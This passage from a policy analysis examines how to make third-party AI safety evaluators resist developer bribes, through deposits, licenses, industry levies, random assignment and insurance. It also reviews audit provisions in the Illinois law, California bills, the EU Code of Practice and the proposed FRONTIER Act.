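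An evaluator who reports less than 0.50 would also lose less if an incident happened. Basing the deposit on a later test of a stored copy of the model would therefore be safer than basing it on events after release. A retest could also free the $160 million within months for use in another decision. If each result took a year, assessing ten models in that time would require $1.6 billion.

### Who has the capital

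A deposit discourages lying only if losing it hurts the person who decides what to report. A small nonprofit could hardly put up $8 million for each assessment, and a single serious incident would cost each of the 20 evaluators $7.22 million at once. A large audit or cybersecurity firm could bear such a loss more easily. Requiring deposits might therefore push out organizations such as METR and leave the work to firms that sell other services to AI developers.

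A donor could give each evaluator $8 million to use as a deposit. The evaluator would have to own the money and be free to spend it on research later, because it would care less about losing money it had to return anyway. Even then, the organization would bear the loss. An employee who secretly took a bribe would lose nothing unless someone found out or the organization tied part of their pay to the same score.

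An insurer or bank could guarantee the deposit for a fee, but this can remove the evaluator's incentive to be accurate. If the guarantor pays the $7.22 million after an incident and cannot recover it, the evaluator loses only the fee, which it pays whether or not it lies. The guarantee preserves this incentive only if the guarantor can collect from the evaluator, charge the evaluator more for its next guarantee, or check its work.

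A valuable license can serve as a deposit that nobody has to raise in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire federally licensed "independent verification organizations." The government would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified did not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. If a license brought in $2 million of profit a year for ten years, losing it would cost the organization up to $20 million, which is more than the $8 million deposit.

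Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, emphasizes competition among licensed verifiers and the government's power to revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. Revocation would be a deterrent if regulators used it. But it would punish false reassurance much more than false alarms, so it would offer little protection against a rival's bribe. Competition could also do harm if developers chose the verifiers, because they could choose lenient ones, as drivers in New York chose lenient garages. A verifier that depended on one or two developers for most of its income might fear losing them more than losing its license.

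The bill also weakens another possible deterrent, lawsuits, by giving licensed verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious physical injury that results from willful misconduct. If a verifier took a bribe to approve a model that then caused $50 billion of property damage but injured nobody, the victims could not sue it under this exception. The immunity would protect honest verifiers from ruinous claims and might persuade more of them to enter the field, but it would also leave corrupt verifiers with less to lose.

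### A levy on developers

AI companies have enough money for deposits or accuracy payments, but an evaluator should not have to rely on the company it is testing. In Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them.

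If the fund paid only flat fees, evaluators would face less of the ordinary pressure to please a client, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. But flat fees would not directly raise the price of a secret bribe. To do that, the fund would need to spend money on accuracy payments, repeat tests or investigations.

A $50 million contribution to the accuracy budget would satisfy Theorem 5 only if the developer's stake were at most $52 million, assuming 20 evaluators and that all reports matter. With five evaluators, the limit would be $13 million. The $960 million budget for the $1 billion stake would pay for one release decision. It would take about 1% of a developer's capital spending if the developer spent $100 billion a year, and about 5% if it spent $19 billion.

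The same contribution would be much more useful alongside deposits, because it could cover the average losses of $7.6 million and leave more than $42 million for testing and repeat tests. But if only reports from 0.90 to 1.00 mattered, the average losses would be $94 million, which is more than the whole contribution.

Developers could still influence a fund that depended on their goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, members could threaten to stop paying after a series of critical reports. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but developers could still lobby over its size and over who ran the fund. The fund's managers would also be attractive targets for bribes, since they could choose a lenient evaluator without changing any report.

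Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating evaluators after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference. A reporting channel makes approaching an evaluator riskier for the briber. Rotation alone seems less likely to help, since Gujarat already had a rotation rule before its reforms and false reports were still common.

### Letting the regulator choose

A regulator could assign evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat reforms. This would prevent the developer from choosing an evaluator it expects to accept a bribe, but it would not change how much any evaluator loses by lying.

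If the developer has to approach strangers, it also runs a greater risk that one of them will report the offer. If each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, approaching five gives a 41% chance of at least one report, and approaching 20 gives an 88% chance. Even a modest chance of exposure could outweigh the $78 million the developer stood to gain from the cash bribe if it risked losing permission to release the model, but not if it faced only a small fine.

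Random assignment would be harder in AI evaluation because so few organizations are qualified. A developer could maintain good relations with all five organizations that might test its model for a particular risk. The regulator would also have to assign tests according to expertise, which would make some assignments easy to predict. And the regulator's own staff might hope for jobs with developers or face political pressure to approve a popular product.

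Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favorable auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body would raise the price of a bribe by making exposure more likely and more expensive. It would need its own technical staff to repeat some of the tests, since a review of paperwork might miss a token budget deliberately set too low.

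### Insurers who would bear the losses

Insurance could put much more money behind a safety judgement. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judge how dangerous a model is.

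Suppose an insurer would have to pay $10 billion after a serious incident. If evaluators reported a 0.95 chance of a year without one when the true chance was 0.90, an insurer that believed them would underestimate its average loss by $500 million. Under the deposit scheme, telling that lie would cost all 20 evaluators a total of $400,000. Hiding even one percentage point of risk would cost the insurer an average of $100 million.

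The insurer would therefore have good reason to repeat tests, investigate its evaluators and refuse to rely on a single report. But the evaluators would not bear the $500 million loss, so a developer could still bribe one of them cheaply if the insurer paid them a fixed salary. Insurance raises the cost of deceiving the insurer, which then has to give its evaluators some of its own financial stake in accurate results.

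This works only if the insurer has to pay for most of the harm. In the earlier example, a serious incident cost the public $95 billion. If a model had a 10% chance of causing one, insurance that covered only $10 billion would have a fair price of $1 billion, before the insurer's costs. A developer that gained slightly more than $1 billion from the release would buy the insurance and go ahead, even though the expected harm to the public was $9.5 billion. Full coverage would make that release unprofitable, but an insurer might be unable to pay $95 billion, especially if the same incident affected several of its customers.

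Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks can be systemic and global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They also argue that insurance needs strong liability laws, because an insurer loses little if the law does not make the developer pay for the harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit coverage from frontier developers that sell to the government.

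Insurers also need a way to estimate the risk, and Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to provide one. If insurers bought assessments from the same few evaluators, a briber would still know whom to approach. But insurers would have a strong reason to find out when those assessments were wrong, and they could spread the cost of checking across many customers.

### Audit laws already in force or on the way

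The clearest American audit requirement is in an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, subject to the bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on results. The audit report must disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest, name the staff involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and it may remove sensitive information from the copy.

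Unlike the forecasts in the release example, this audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to estimate the chance of an incident, and the Act does not link the size of a release to the auditor's opinion. A payer that wanted to use accuracy payments would have to ask a separate question, such as how likely a second audit is to find a serious violation.

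The ban on pay that depends on results restricts payments from the developer. It seems to allow an accuracy payment from the state or an independent fund, or a deposit held by someone else. This is less clear if the money comes from a levy on the same developer. The ban on financial interests could also be a problem for insurers, because an insurer that would lose billions of dollars if a developer's model caused an incident arguably has a financial interest in that developer, even though it also has a reason to be careful as a result.

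In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). AI Frontiers describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a developer defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. A developer could therefore value a favorable certificate even if it had no effect on the release.

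The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessments in specified situations, according to Tech Policy Press. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing it is voluntary. Requiring an outside evaluator also does not determine who chooses the evaluator or how much the evaluator would lose by giving a false report.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

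The FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois. It would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and auditors would face the same bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on results. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and report at least every six months.

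Two of the bill's provisions would make bribery harder. The verifier would send each report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to bargain over an unwelcome conclusion before the government saw it. The official could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings. This would allow back-checks like those in Gujarat, although the bill does not require that the official order them at random or that the first verifier's pay depend on the result.

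The verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent and whether there were enough of them.

The bill would still let the developer choose its verifier, and it requires only one. With one verifier and a $1 billion stake, the payment budget in the release example is $19.2 billion if all reports matter and $192 billion if only those above 0.90 do. The bill would also let the government suspend a model completely if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is sensible, but it makes the smallest possible release zero, so no finite budget would satisfy Theorem 5.

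If the bill became law, it could also replace the requirements in Illinois. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to catastrophic-risk audits, and it names the Illinois law as a target.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its current form this year. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 other AI measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators also blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills in September.

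The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If the current Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass after the change of control, but a new version could treat verifiers' pay and immunity differently.

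On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that commits participating companies to independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. A company could withdraw from the accord more easily than it could ignore a law. The companies could still use it to test the funding arrangements, for example by letting the committee assign auditors and pay for repeat tests from a common fund.
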